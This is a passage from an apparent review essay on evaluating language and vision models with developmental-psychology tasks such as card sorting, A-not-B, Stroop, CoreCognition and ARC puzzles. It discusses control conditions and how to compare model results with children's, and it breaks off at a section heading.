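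The models tested are now about two years old or older, so these results are poor evidence about whether a current model would still do worse than a four-year-old.

### Two card-sorting studies that seem to disagree

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test requires the test-taker to work out a rule and then switch to a new one. The test-taker matches each card to one of four others by colour, shape or number, and learns only whether the match was right. The rule changes without warning once the test-taker has found it.

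Two studies gave the test to models and reached opposite conclusions. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2025) found that models did far worse than healthy adults. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) found that models could match or beat people. The studies differ in almost every way that could affect the result.

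| | de Langis and colleagues | Hao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Eight open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, plus two small reasoning models | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Input | Text, and pictures for two models | Text and pictures for all models |
| Instructions | Vague, as for people, or with a suggested strategy | Say that the rule uses only one feature |
| Reasoning | None, except in the reasoning models | Direct answers and step-by-step reasoning |
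| Rule changes | After 10 to 15 cards | After ten right answers in a row |
| Main score | Percentage of cards sorted correctly | Number of rules completed in 64 cards |
| Adults | 77%, from a 1997 study | 95% of the maximum, from 30 people |

To complete a rule, a model has to sort ten cards in a row correctly, so a model that is right on a third of the cards will almost never complete one. The table below gives the percentage of the five rules each model completed, followed by the percentage of cards it sorted correctly, which we calculated from the number of mistakes Hao and colleagues report.

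| | Text, direct answer | Text, step by step | Pictures, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 / 39 | 100 / 87 | 96 / 85 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 / 38 | 96 / 84 | 58 / 69 |
| GPT-4o | 6 / 37 | 92 / 85 | 50 / 71 |

On the second measure, the 30 adults scored about 85%. The open models in the other study scored between 12% and 41% with the basic instructions. The two studies largely agree that the models could not do the task when they had to answer directly. The "human-level flexibility" appeared only when the models could reason in writing.

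Reasoning isn't a complete explanation, because de Langis and colleagues also tested two reasoning models, and both scored low. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, scored between 22% and 53% depending on the prompt, and a reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B never scored above 30%. Both often failed to finish within 30,000 tokens and sometimes invented cards. Larger models may make better use of the extra tokens, but comparing the two papers can't confirm this because they have no model in common.

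The models also completed fewer rules when Hao and colleagues stopped telling them that the rule would never combine features. The average fell from 4.8 to 2.6 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 4.6 to 3.5 for GPT-4o, and from 5.0 to 4.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of Gemini's flexibility had evidently depended on being told what sort of rule to look for.

De Langis and colleagues went further and told their models to keep the rule after a right answer, choose a different one after a wrong answer, and ignore all but the latest messages. This nearly turns the test into one of following instructions. A model that followed this strategy exactly would make about two mistakes per rule, so with 10 to 15 cards per rule it would sort 80% to 87% of them correctly. The best results were 53%, from the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, and 52%, from Qwen2-72B. These models had a good strategy and didn't carry it out,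 so their difficulty can't have been only in inventing one.

Using pictures added a task demand in the study by Hao and colleagues, because the model also had to read the cards. GPT-4o read the number of shapes on a card correctly 97% of the time. Each trial shows five cards, so if its errors were independent, it would misread at least one card in about 16% of trials. A misreading can lead to a wrong match, and one wrong match breaks a run of ten correct ones.

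To check for contamination, the researchers disguised the test as a survey of alien planets, with orbits, atmospheres and moons in place of shapes, colours and numbers. The results were similar, so the models probably had not memorised particular cards, though they could still have learned the general strategy from descriptions of the test.

A prompt can also easily make a capable model look inflexible. When asked to play someone with poor inhibitory control, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 1.5 rules on average instead of 5. Hao and colleagues take such results as a hint that models and brains may switch between rules in similar ways. The results could equally show that the model had learned about people with brain injuries and could imitate them, which the researchers partly concede.

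### Do models stick to the old rule?

Three-year-olds fail the children's card sort by continuing to use the old rule after the rule changes. A model that fails the Wisconsin test by choosing at random has a different problem, so the kind of mistake matters as much as the score.

The two versions of the study by de Langis and colleagues contradict each other on whether language models perseverate, meaning that they keep following the old rule after it changes. In the earlier version, *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), between 31% and 50% of all answers followed the old rule. In the published version, the same six models followed it in only 2% to 9% of answers with the basic instructions, and most of their mistakes followed neither the old rule nor the new one. The earlier result looks like perseveration, while the later one suggests that the models never settled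 on a rule, which is also the published paper's explanation. Both versions used the same models and number of cards, so the difference probably comes from the prompts, the cards or the way the researchers classified mistakes.

Even a perfect player will make some perseverative errors in this test, because nobody announces when the rule changes. The player finds out by applying the old rule once more and seeing that it no longer works. With step-by-step reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed five rules and made 6.3 perseverative errors on average, only about one more than it had to. In the children's card sort, the experimenter announces the new rule, so a child doesn't need to make an error to discover the change.

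In the earlier paper, the researchers excluded reasoning because, they argued, the human tests demand quick responses and so measure automatic thinking, which would give a model that writes out its reasoning an unfair advantage. This argument is weaker for card sorting than for tasks that people do in half a second, because an adult taking the Wisconsin test can think "it isn't colour any more, so I'll try shape". A model that may reply only with a number cannot write that thought down.

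### The same answer 25 times in a row

The A-not-B error, in which infants search for a toy where they found it before, is a simpler case of sticking with an old response. Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning*, turned it into a test for language models by replacing the two hiding places with the two options of a multiple-choice question. The prompt gave 3 to 25 solved examples, all with the right answer A, then a question of the same kind whose right answer was B. In the comparison condition, the examples didn't all have the same answer.

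The questions came from four existing benchmarks, on arithmetic (MathQA), common sense (CommonsenseQA), cause and effect (Winogrande) and science (SciQ). The table shows the percentage of final questions answered correctly after 25 ordinary examples and after 25 examples whose answer was always A.

| Model | Arithmetic | Common sense | Cause and effect | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70b | 28 / 24 | 92 / 90 | 86 / 78 | 100 / 100 |
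| Llama3-8b | 36 / 6 | 92 / 62 | 50 / 28 | 96 / 90 |
| Qwen1.5-72b | 50 / 28 | 94 / 92 | 82 / 82 | 92 / 94 |
| Qwen1.5-7b | 86 / 92 | 98 / 96 | 98 / 96 | 96 / 94 |

The drop of up to 83.3% described in the abstract is Llama3-8b's fall from 36% to 6% in arithmetic, or 30 percentage points. Even the starting score is oddly low, because a model that knows no arithmetic should get about half of two-option questions right. Both Llama models scored far below that. Llama3-70b's score on cause and effect also jumped from 32% after three ordinary examples to 76% after five. Some replies may have contained no usable answer. Every percentage in the results is an even number, which suggests that each score is based on 50 questions, not the 100 that the paper mentions.

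Han and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more easily misled. After 25 examples, the two small models lost an average of 20.8% of their accuracy and the two large ones lost 8.7%. But the small models' loss came entirely from Llama3-8b, since Qwen1.5-7b's gains and losses cancelled out. With three examples, Qwen1.5-7b's arithmetic accuracy rose from 64% to 88% when the examples all had the answer A. It may have tended to choose the second option, which was always the right answer to the final question in that condition. A fairer comparison would keep B as the right answer to the final question and change only the examples.

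Han and colleagues see the errors as a lack of inhibitory control, comparable to that of infants. The models may instead have drawn a reasonable inference. Examples in a prompt are meant to show the model what to do, and if the right answers were in random positions, 25 As in a row would come up about once in 34 million prompts. The position of the earlier answers is therefore evidence about the next one, and a model unsure of the arithmetic would be sensible to use it.

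Suppose the pattern makes A nine times as likely as B. If a model is 60% sure from the question itself that the answer is B, taking the pattern into account lowers the probability of B to 14%, so the model should answer A. If it is 99% sure, the probability of B falls only to 92%. On this account, the pattern should cause the largest losses where models are least certain, and losses were indeed largest in arithmetic and smallest in science.

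Llama3-8b's fall from 92% to 62% on common-sense questions is harder to justify, because the model normally got those questions right. To separate the two explanations, testers could tell the model that the answer positions are random. The run of As would then no longer be evidence about the next answer, so a model that still followed it would be making an error closer to the infants'.

Infants may make this error partly because they take the adult's attention as a sign that they are being taught where the toy belongs. In 2008, József Topál and colleagues reported that ten-month-olds made the error much less often when the adult hid the toy without looking at them or speaking to them. However, the infants see the toy go into its new hiding place, whereas a model that can't solve an arithmetic problem hasn't been shown the answer.

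### Naming the ink, not the word

In the Stroop task, people have to override a habit formed by years of reading. Adults asked to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue are slower than usual but nearly always right. The task suits models in one respect, because they too have had far more practice with words than with colours.

In a text version of the Stroop test, the prompt states the ink colour, which people would normally have to see for themselves. One task in *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) gives both a word and the colour of its ink, then asks for the colour. A model only has to copy the right word from the sentence, but small models can still fail. In *CogBattery* (2026), which also gave its tasks as text, models' accuracy fell from 92.6% when the word and the colour matched to 55.5% when they didn't, while people's fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. The drop was much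 closer to people's for models with at least 27 billion parameters.

Text also removes the time pressure that makes some of these tasks hard, so nothing pushes a model to respond before it has read the instruction. On the go/no-go task in *CogBattery*, people responded when they shouldn't have on 21.4% of the relevant trials, while the nine largest models never did.

In *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, published in PNAS Nexus in 2026, Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) used pictures instead, with 1 to 40 coloured words in each. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to read the words or name their colours. The words and colours all matched in some lists, none matched in others, and some lists were mixed. Other lists contained unrelated office words or strings of Xs.

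With five mismatched words, GPT-4o named the colours with 91% accuracy. According to Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, this fell to 57% with ten words and 15% with 40, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was steady up to 20 words but fell to 24% with 40. *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) reports lower accuracy with 40 words, at 1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude.

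The controls make this study convincing. Both models named the colours of long rows of Xs almost perfectly, so they could identify the colours and keep their place in the list. They also read the words almost perfectly, and their accuracy remained excellent when the words and colours matched. It dropped only when the word and the colour conflicted.

Longer lists give a model more chances to make a mistake, but that doesn't explain the collapse either, because GPT-4o did much worse than independent errors would predict. With independent errors, a model that gets 91% of five-word lists right would get 83% of ten-word lists and 47% of 40-word lists right, even if a single mistake made a whole list wrong.

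The models may have been following their own earlier answers. Whatever a model writes becomes part of its input. Once it has read out a few words instead of naming their colours, its input contains a run of examples of the wrong task, much like the run of As. This could also explain why accuracy on mismatched words fell to nearly zero in the mixed lists. When a word and its colour match, reading and naming give the same answer, so each match makes the model's answers look more like a list of words it has read. People also find mismatched words harder when most of the other words match. Asking about one word at a time, with the full list still in the picture, would show whether the model's own answers were causing the errors.

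Patel and colleagues attribute the failures to the design of transformers, which they think lack a mechanism that can enforce a goal over a strong habit, as executive control does in people. The behaviour they report fits this explanation, but it would also fit a lack of practice at naming colours in long lists. Patel told Dolan that with more training data the models could probably handle longer lists, but he would consider that a task-specific skill rather than general control.

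The researchers later found similar problems in GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, 2025 models that several generations have since followed. Digital Today describes the improvement over the older models as limited. Some of the newer models solved the task almost perfectly when they wrote a program to identify the colours. Patel considers this cheating, like blurring your vision to avoid reading the words. He is right for a study of attention, because using a program doesn't test whether the model can resist reading the words. The program is still useful to someone who only needs the colours.

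The wording of the question can itself produce a Stroop effect. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) showed models single coloured words and asked, "What color is the word in this image?" Most models gave the written word when it conflicted with the ink. The paper compares the question's ambiguity with what people face in the classic task, but experimenters normally tell people to name the ink. A model that sees "blue" written in red and answers "blue" may have misunderstood the question. When the researchers told one model to ignore the word and give only the ink colour, it was still right just 31.1% of the time, which is much better evidence of interference.

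The flanker task needs a similar check. De Langis and colleagues gave models rows of letters such as "BBCBB", in which the middle letter calls for one response and the letters around it call for another. The models were right on 40% to 60% of these rows, compared with 93% to 96% for people. The models were nearly perfect on rows such as "XXCXX", but every letter in those rows calls for the same response, so a model can succeed without finding the middle. The researchers acknowledged in an earlier paper that models may have had trouble with the idea of a centre. Rows in which the outer letters call for no response would test this, because a model that can't find the middle letter should fail on those as well.

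## Ruling out other explanations of a score

A model that sorts "XXCXX" correctly may not have found the middle letter, and a model that fails on a picture may not have seen it properly. Researchers need control conditions to check for these possibilities. Psychologists have used such conditions for more than a century, with animals and later with infants.

### A horse and a bouncing climber

Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* retells the story of Clever Hans, a German horse who was famous in 1904 for answering questions by tapping a hoof. He seemed to do arithmetic, read clocks and recognise playing cards. Sceptics suspected the trainer of signalling to him, but Hans could still answer when the trainer was away, and an official study concluded that his abilities were real.

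Sending the trainer away ruled out a trick by the trainer, but anyone else who knew the answer could still have been giving it away. By 1907, the psychologist Oscar Pfungst had worked out what was happening by varying what the questioner knew and what the horse could see. A horse that could add should have succeeded regardless, but Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. He had been watching for slight, involuntary changes in the questioner's expression that showed him when to stop tapping. Pfungst couldn't suppress these changes in his own expression even when he tried.

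The wording of a question can give away the answer to a model, much as a tester's face can. The equivalent of Pfungst's test is to keep the question and remove what it asks about. Luo and colleagues did this in their 2026 conservation study. Models still answered that a quantity had stayed the same when the pictures were blank, and they gave that answer about 70% of the time when there were no pictures at all.

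The dispute over infants and the "helper" shows how hard it can be to think of the right control. The 2007 experimenters had checked whether infants simply preferred upward movement to downward movement, or animate objects to inanimate ones. They had not checked whether infants liked to see the climber bounce. The 2012 study tested this with three versions of the scenes:

| Where the climber bounced | Prediction if infants prefer helpers | Prediction if infants like bouncing | What infants preferred |
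|---|---|---|---|
| At the top, after being helped | Helper | Helper | Helper |
| At the bottom, after being hindered | Helper | Hinderer | Hinderer |
| In both places | Helper | Neither | Neither |

Both explanations predict the same choice in the original version, so only the other two versions can tell them apart. But a control can introduce a problem of its own. The 2015 reply argued that the new scenes had hidden the climber's goal. If so, infants who do prefer helpers would have had no helper to recognise.

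The 37-laboratory replication of 2024 found that infants had no significant preference for the helper. A year earlier, Kosoy and colleagues had given LaMDA its only perfect ten for preferring the helper, on a scale that rewarded answering as children do. If infants have no such preference, LaMDA's answer didn't match theirs. The replication doesn't prove that infants can't tell helping from hindering, since they might notice the difference and not care. But anyone who adapts a child's task should first check whether other laboratories have replicated the finding, because controls on the model can't correct a mistake about how children behave.

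### Has the model seen the test?

Textbooks and websites often describe the classic child tasks along with their answers. If these descriptions are in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination, the model may pass by recognising the test. Mitchell also warns of approximate retrieval, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati's term for piecing an answer together from similar questions without having seen the exact one.

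The most obvious check is to test models on new items. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 have reportedly trained on public puzzles from ARC, the harder set of grid puzzles on which Mitchell's group based ConceptARC. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) therefore introduced 50 new puzzles. To pass a puzzle, a model had to use the puzzle's rule in five ways. Five models passed 21% to 58% of the public puzzles but only 1% to 8% of the new ones.

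Contamination may explain part of that drop, but the new puzzles are probably also harder. The researchers kept a puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it, which is a low bar, and they didn't run a formal study with people. Giving both sets to the same people would help separate the two explanations. If people do equally well on old and new puzzles and a model does much worse on the new ones, difficulty is an unlikely reason. New items can also end up in training data once they are published.

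An easier check is to change a test's surface details. Martha Lewis and Mitchell used puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to?" They then reordered the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and told the test-taker the new order. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did substantially worse.

It is hard to know how much to change a test. Renaming Sally and Anne leaves a story that a model can easily recognise. An unfamiliar alphabet removes more of the familiarity, but it also adds a task demand, because the model has to keep track of the new order. Results from people help here because they show that someone who understands the puzzle can still solve it despite the extra work.

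A third check keeps a problem's familiar appearance but changes a detail that reverses the right answer. A model that only recognises the problem should then give the old answer. This is a powerful test if the change is easy to see. But a model that has seen many trick questions may pass the reversed version only because it treats familiar problems as tricks, so it needs to get both the original and the reversed version right.

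### CoreCognition: twelve abilities, 230 models

Li and colleagues used reversed answers in one part of CoreCognition, the largest attempt so far to test models on abilities that children acquire early. The 2025 benchmark has 1,503 questions about pictures and videos, covering 12 abilities. The researchers tested 230 models with 11 prompts (219 models according to an appendix, after they removed those that gave too many unusable answers). They asked each multiple-choice question several times with the options in different positions, and averaged the results.

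The table shows the percentage of questions that people and three of the models answered correctly. "Early", "middle" and "late" stand for Piaget's sensorimotor, concrete operational and formal operational stages.

| Ability | Stage | People | GPT-4o | o1 | InternVL3-78B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing where one object ends and another begins | Early | 86 | 87 | 79 | 81 |
| Continuity of partly hidden objects | Early | 79 | 63 | 64 | 59 |
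| Object permanence | Early | 88 | 53 | 57 | 64 |
| Spatial layout | Early | 76 | 68 | 61 | 59 |
| Perceptual constancy (a distant object hasn't shrunk) | Early | 91 | 81 | 88 | 80 |
| Intuitive physics | Middle | 92 | 59 | 75 | 52 |
| Perspective-taking | Middle | 92 | 43 | 55 | 71 |
| Conservation | Middle | 89 | 70 | 78 | 74 |
| Categories and ordering | Middle | 72 | 58 | 75 | 40 |
| Understanding intentions | Late | 82 | 85 | 88 | 34 |
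| Mechanical reasoning | Late | 88 | 78 | 85 | 55 |
| Tool use | Late | 92 | 97 | 98 | 91 |

People averaged 87.0%, o1 74.9% and GPT-4o 69.3%. (In the paper's text, the gap between people and o1 is 15.9 points, but in its table the gap is 12.1.) The models do best on the abilities that children acquire last, and Li and colleagues conclude from this that models lack core knowledge.

Li and colleagues also compared models with between 1 billion and 110 billion parameters. For seven of the nine early and middle abilities, scores rose significantly less with size than for the late abilities, and perspective-taking scores fell. Models trained to reason at length did no better than their ordinary counterparts on most abilities. The most useful prompt was a short description of the ability being tested, which raised accuracy by more than 6%. Li and colleagues suggest that the description helps a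 model retrieve knowledge it already has.

The prompt could also give the answer away. For example, the statement "objects do not cease to exist when out of sight" is a strong hint about where the ball is. Luo and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the CoreCognition researchers, later gave 12 models a definition of conservation before each question. The models still did well when the quantity stayed the same and almost always failed when it changed, so at least for conservation, the definition didn't make them look more carefully.

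### Concept Hacking and the narrowing bridge

Li and colleagues made altered versions of 45 questions to find out whether right answers came from understanding. They call the method Concept Hacking. One question shows a bridge stretching out to sea and asks about its width. The bridge is equally wide all along but looks narrower in the distance. The altered picture has the same viewpoint and surroundings, but the bridge actually gets narrower.

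| Ordinary bridge | Altered bridge | Li and colleagues' interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model has the core knowledge |
| Right | Wrong | The model used a shortcut |
| Wrong | Right | The model lacks the knowledge and was right by accident |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model lacks the knowledge |

GPT-4o's answer was that the altered bridge only seemed to narrow because of its converging lines. This is a good explanation of the ordinary picture, and GPT-4o apparently reused it regardless of whether it fit the altered one.

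Most models did better than guessing on both the ordinary and the altered questions but worse than people, and almost none did equally well on both. Some, including GPT-4o, did well on the ordinary questions but worse than guessing on the altered ones. Li and colleagues plot these results on a graph but give no figures for individual models. With 45 pairs, a model's score on either kind of question has a margin of error of up to about 15 percentage points. Each ability also has fewer than four pairs on average, too few to show that a model uses shortcuts for one ability and not for another.

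Guessing can also produce these results. If both questions in a pair have two options, a model that guesses will get both right a quarter of the time and will seem to use a shortcut another quarter of the time. The four interpretations therefore apply only to a pattern across many pairs.

The shape of the altered bridge is also harder to judge by eye. A model can answer the ordinary question from general knowledge, but for the altered one it has to detect whether the sides converge faster than distance alone would make them. A model that handled perspective perfectly but was poor at detecting visual detail would fail and look as if it had used a shortcut. People did well on both versions, so they must be able to see the difference. To check whether a model can too, a tester could show it both pictures together and ask which bridge gets narrower.

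### Do the CoreCognition conclusions hold?

The main conclusion depends on which abilities count as early. Li and colleagues put understanding intentions, which they say matures at around 12, in the last stage. But their example is realising that someone who reaches for a cup wants to drink, and psychologists have tested whether infants understand goals of this kind. Spelke thinks knowledge of agents is among the systems infants are born with. Li and colleagues also put tool use in the last stage, although the three- to seven-year-olds in the study by Yiu and colleagues chose a useful object 85% of the time.

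Moving those two abilities greatly narrows the gap between early and late scores. As Li and colleagues group them, GPT-4o averages 71% on the early abilities, 57% on the middle ones and 87% on the late ones, so even in their order its scores don't rise steadily with age. With intentions and tool use in the early group, it averages 76% on the early abilities and 78% on mechanical reasoning, the only late ability left. The gap shrinks from 16 points to about one for GPT-4o, and from about 21 points to nine for o1.

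Seven of the 30 models in the paper's main table show the opposite pattern, scoring 55% to 83% on perspective-taking and 24% to 35% on intentions. InternVL3-78B-Instruct, for example, scored 71% on perspective-taking and 34% on intentions, whereas GPT-4o scored 43% and 85%. None of the other 23 models scored below 50% on intentions. The seven come from several developers, so I suspect a difference in how the researchers ran or scored these models, though I can't rule out a real difference in ability.

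The questions also differ in how much they demand of the model's vision. In one kind of object permanence question, someone hides a ball under a cup and shuffles the cups, and the model has to say where the ball is. A five-month-old who expects a box to block a screen would fail this task. The model has to follow several identical cups across video frames, and it could lose track of the right one while still assuming that the ball exists. Repeating the task with transparent cups would help, because a model that still picked the wrong cup would have a problem with tracking or vision, not object permanence.

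Li and colleagues deliberately made the questions harder than children's tasks because they were testing systems with a lot of adult knowledge. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but questions about an ability that appears early in children can still be hard. The questions also differ in format, since tool-use questions need only a single picture and conservation questions need video. Li and colleagues found the same general pattern for each type of input, which is reassuring, but the single-picture group had fewer than ten questions about object permanence.

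The paper's main graph also divides each score by its chance level. A score of 80% then counts as 1.6 with two options and 3.2 with four, so abilities tested with more options look better. The raw scores show a similar trend, so dividing by chance exaggerates the differences but didn't create the trend.

In the conservation study by Luo and colleagues, model size accounted for only 2% of the variation between models on videos in which the quantity stayed the same, but 24% on videos in which it changed. If many models favour the answer "the same", they will tend to get the first kind of video right whatever their ability, which leaves little room for real improvement to show. CoreCognition may have missed some gains for the same reason, because it has altered versions of only 45 of its questions. Models of different sizes also tend to differ in age and training, and neither study can fully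 separate these effects from the effect of size.

The newest models in CoreCognition's main table date from the first half of 2025, and later results suggest that the gaps it reports are out of date. GPT-5 came fairly close to adults on the rebuilt toddler tasks in *BabyVLM-V2*, and by November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra rarely failed an attempt at a prompt in Humanity's First Exam, much of which is visual. Neither test uses the same questions as CoreCognition, so these results don't show whether current models still do worse on perspective-taking than on tool use. But they are good evidence that models of this general kind can learn to do simple visual tasks.

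### Right answers from unintended rules

ConceptARC showed that a model can get a puzzle right without the intended rule. Mitchell's group has since published more detailed results.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025; updated for NeurIPS 2026) used 480 puzzles based on 16 concepts. In the version shown here, the models could run Python code.

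| Model | Right grids, from text | Intended rule among those right grids | Right grids, from pictures | Intended rule among all picture puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People, who saw only pictures, got 73% of the grids right. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports 25% for GPT-4 and 91% for people from the same original study. The 73% figure is for one attempt per puzzle, and the 91% figure is probably for more than one.

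One puzzle shows a row of colours, and the intended rule is to output the middle one. Claude's rule was to find the rarest colours and output the one with the second-smallest code number. This matched every example and happened to give the right answer, but it would fail on a new row in which the middle colour had a different code. A tester who doubts a model's stated rule can write a puzzle for which that rule and the intended one give different answers.

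The gap between people and models could be smaller than 91% against 73% suggests, because 18.8% of people's rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear for the researchers to classify. People gave the intended rule for 91.1% of the rest. Their rate across all correct grids would be 74%, about the same as the models', if every unclassified rule was wrong, and 93% if every one was right. The true rate is probably nearer 93%, because someone who types a vague explanation may still have understood the puzzle.

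Classifying rules also takes judgment, and pairs of annotators agreed on about 85% of a sample. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 puzzles, its rule got the same classification all three times on only about 55% of the puzzles. The overall rates were stable, but one answer is not enough to show which rule a model uses for a particular puzzle.

Beger and colleagues acknowledge the objection that people might also have found numerical shortcuts if they had been given the colours as numbers, as the models were. Nobody has tested this. The group set out to challenge the claim that a high score establishes humanlike abstraction, and the results still show that a high score on the number version isn't enough.

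When given pictures, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, so their scores understated what they had worked out. The researchers found visual errors, such as an object slightly out of place, in 49% to 77% of the puzzles, depending on the model.

Poor vision seems to have affected more than the last step, because it also stopped the models from finding many of the rules. Across all puzzles, whether or not its answer was right, Claude stated the intended rule for about 57% when it had text and 14% when it had pictures. For o3, the figures were 57% and 40%.

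The required answer format can also hide an ability. Without Python, Claude's score on text puzzles rose from 60.2% to 72.5% when the researchers accepted correct grids in the wrong format. Having to write out large grids may also lower scores. In puzzles about tidying up a pattern, where the solver has to copy out most of the grid, o3 got 47% right and people 89%. In counting puzzles, where the answer is often a single short row, o3 got 80% and people 61%. Similarly, Chen and colleagues point out that children can draw a solution before they can put it into words. Comparing written answers with probabilities, as Hu and Frank did, is another way to look for hidden abilities.

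### Using one rule in five ways

If someone has understood a rule, they should be able to do more with it than solve one puzzle. For *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell gave models the examples from an ARC puzzle and set five further tasks:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five new examples follows it
- make up an example
- repair a faulty example
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

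On the ordinary version of 400 public puzzles, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all scored between 84% and 89%. But Gemini passed all five further tasks on 58% of the puzzles, and Claude on only 38%. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest ordinary score of the five models, at 63%, but passed all the further tasks as often as Claude.

Some of the drop is arithmetic, as it was in Humanity's First Exam, because a model that has to pass all five tasks has more chances to fail. The researchers also compared variety with repetition, using 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed every task. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when it did the five tasks once each, and in 20.2% when it did one typical task five times. Varied tasks therefore exposed more failures, but most of the failures would have turned up by repeating the same task.

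GPT-5.4's programs were much more reliable than its other answers. It failed at least one of ten new sets of questions on 15 of these 20 puzzles, but none of its programs failed when the researchers tested them on up to 10,000 further examples. It had evidently found the rule and could state it exactly, but sometimes didn't apply it.

The paper presents another result as strong evidence of inconsistency, but I think the evidence is much weaker. On the public puzzles, when a model's program was right and its answer to another task was wrong, the program and the answer agreed only 21% of the time. But a wrong answer should nearly always disagree with a correct program. It would be more informative to know how often models with a correct program then gave a wrong answer.

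The judging task shows why testers should work out what a model could score without using the rule. About 71% of the examples were faulty, so a model that called every example faulty would judge all five correctly on 16% of the new puzzles. Gemini scored 19% and MiniMax M2.5 scored 14%. On the new puzzles, GPT-5.4 caught every example in which the researchers had changed the colour of a patch, but accepted 47% of those based on people's mistakes. A test with only colour changes would have made it seem much better at recognising the rule.

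PotARCin has no formal comparison with people, and nobody has measured how many people who solve a puzzle would also pass all five of the other tasks. Writing a program is hard for most adults, so we can't assume that they would.

### Which control tests which explanation

Mitchell draws six principles from the studies of animals, infants and models. A version of the principles appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2026, according to Mitchell's publication list.

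1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human qualities in other things.
2. Doubt your hypothesis and other people's, and design controls for the alternatives.
3. Vary the test items to see whether the ability is robust and general.
4. Ask how the system produces its answers.
5. Separate performance from competence.
6. Study the errors, and take negative results seriously.

This section relies mostly on the second principle, which is the easiest to overlook when a benchmark has a single accuracy score. The table applies this principle to the explanations discussed so far.

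| Score | Another explanation | Control | Result that supports the other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | The wording gives the answer away | Remove the picture or the key sentence | The score stays high |
| Pass | The model favours one answer | Pair each item with one that has the opposite answer | It gets one of each pair right and the other wrong |
| Pass | The model has seen the test | Give new items to the model and to people | Only the model's score falls |
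| Pass | The model recognises a familiar type of problem | Keep the appearance and change the fact that decides the answer | It gives the familiar answer |
| Pass | The choice depends on an irrelevant feature, such as a bounce | Move the feature to the other option | The choice moves with it |
| Pass | A different rule happens to work | Use an item for which the two rules give different answers | It follows the unintended rule |
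| Fail | The model can't see the material properly | Ask it to describe the picture, or describe the picture for it | It describes the picture wrongly, or passes with the description |
| Fail | The model misunderstood the question | Add a solved example with a different answer | The score rises |
| Fail | The model lost track of something | Leave everything visible throughout | It still fails |
| Fail | The answer is hard to produce | Accept other formats, or ask for a shorter answer | The score rises |
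| Fail | The model knows the rule but applies it unreliably | Ask for the rule, then repeat the item | The rule is right but the answers vary |
| Fail | The question or answer key is faulty | Give the item to people | People disagree with the key or with each other |

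## Comparing a model's results with children's

Control conditions help to show what a model's score reflects, but they don't show whether its results resemble a child's. Researchers can compare the two in at least three ways:

1. **Overall accuracy:** Does the model get as many questions right as children of a certain age?
2. **Item difficulty:** Does it have trouble with the same questions as children?
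3. **Wrong answers:** When it gets a question wrong, does it give the same wrong answer as children?

A model's results can be compared with children's by overall accuracy, by which questions each gets wrong, and by the reasons for their errors. Each comparison is stricter than the one before. If a child and a model both get half the questions right on an arithmetic test, they are equally accurate, but the child may have solved the easy half and the model the hard half. Even if they miss the same questions, they may do so for different reasons. Children who subtract 18 from 34 sometimes answer 24, because they take the smaller digit from the larger one in each column. A model that answers 17 is also wrong, but probably for a different reason.

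A model that gave every answer exactly as often as children do would match them in all three ways. Very few studies have enough data from children to look beyond overall accuracy. (KIVA, for instance, tested 42 children.)

### Putting children and questions on one scale

Even accuracy is hard to compare, because children of different ages often answer different questions. In tasks from LEVANTE, an international project that collects data on children's learning, a program chooses questions to suit each child. A five-year-old naming numbers and a twelve-year-old working with fractions might both get 60% right, although the older child knows far more mathematics.

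The Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, deals with this by placing children and questions on the same scale. Each child has an ability, θ (theta), and each question has a difficulty, δ (delta). The probability that the child answers the question correctly is

P(right) = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

where e is about 2.718. Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters. If they are equal, the child has a 50% chance of being right. If the child's ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, the chance is 73%, and if it is one unit lower, the chance is 27%. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the answers, so 60% on hard questions leads to a higher ability than 60% on easy ones.

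Because children can guess, the LEVANTE researchers set the minimum probability of a correct answer at the chance level. With four options, that minimum is 25%, and a child whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of being right. From the abilities and difficulties, the researchers can estimate how each child would have done on every question, including those the child never saw.

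### Measuring the difference between wrong answers

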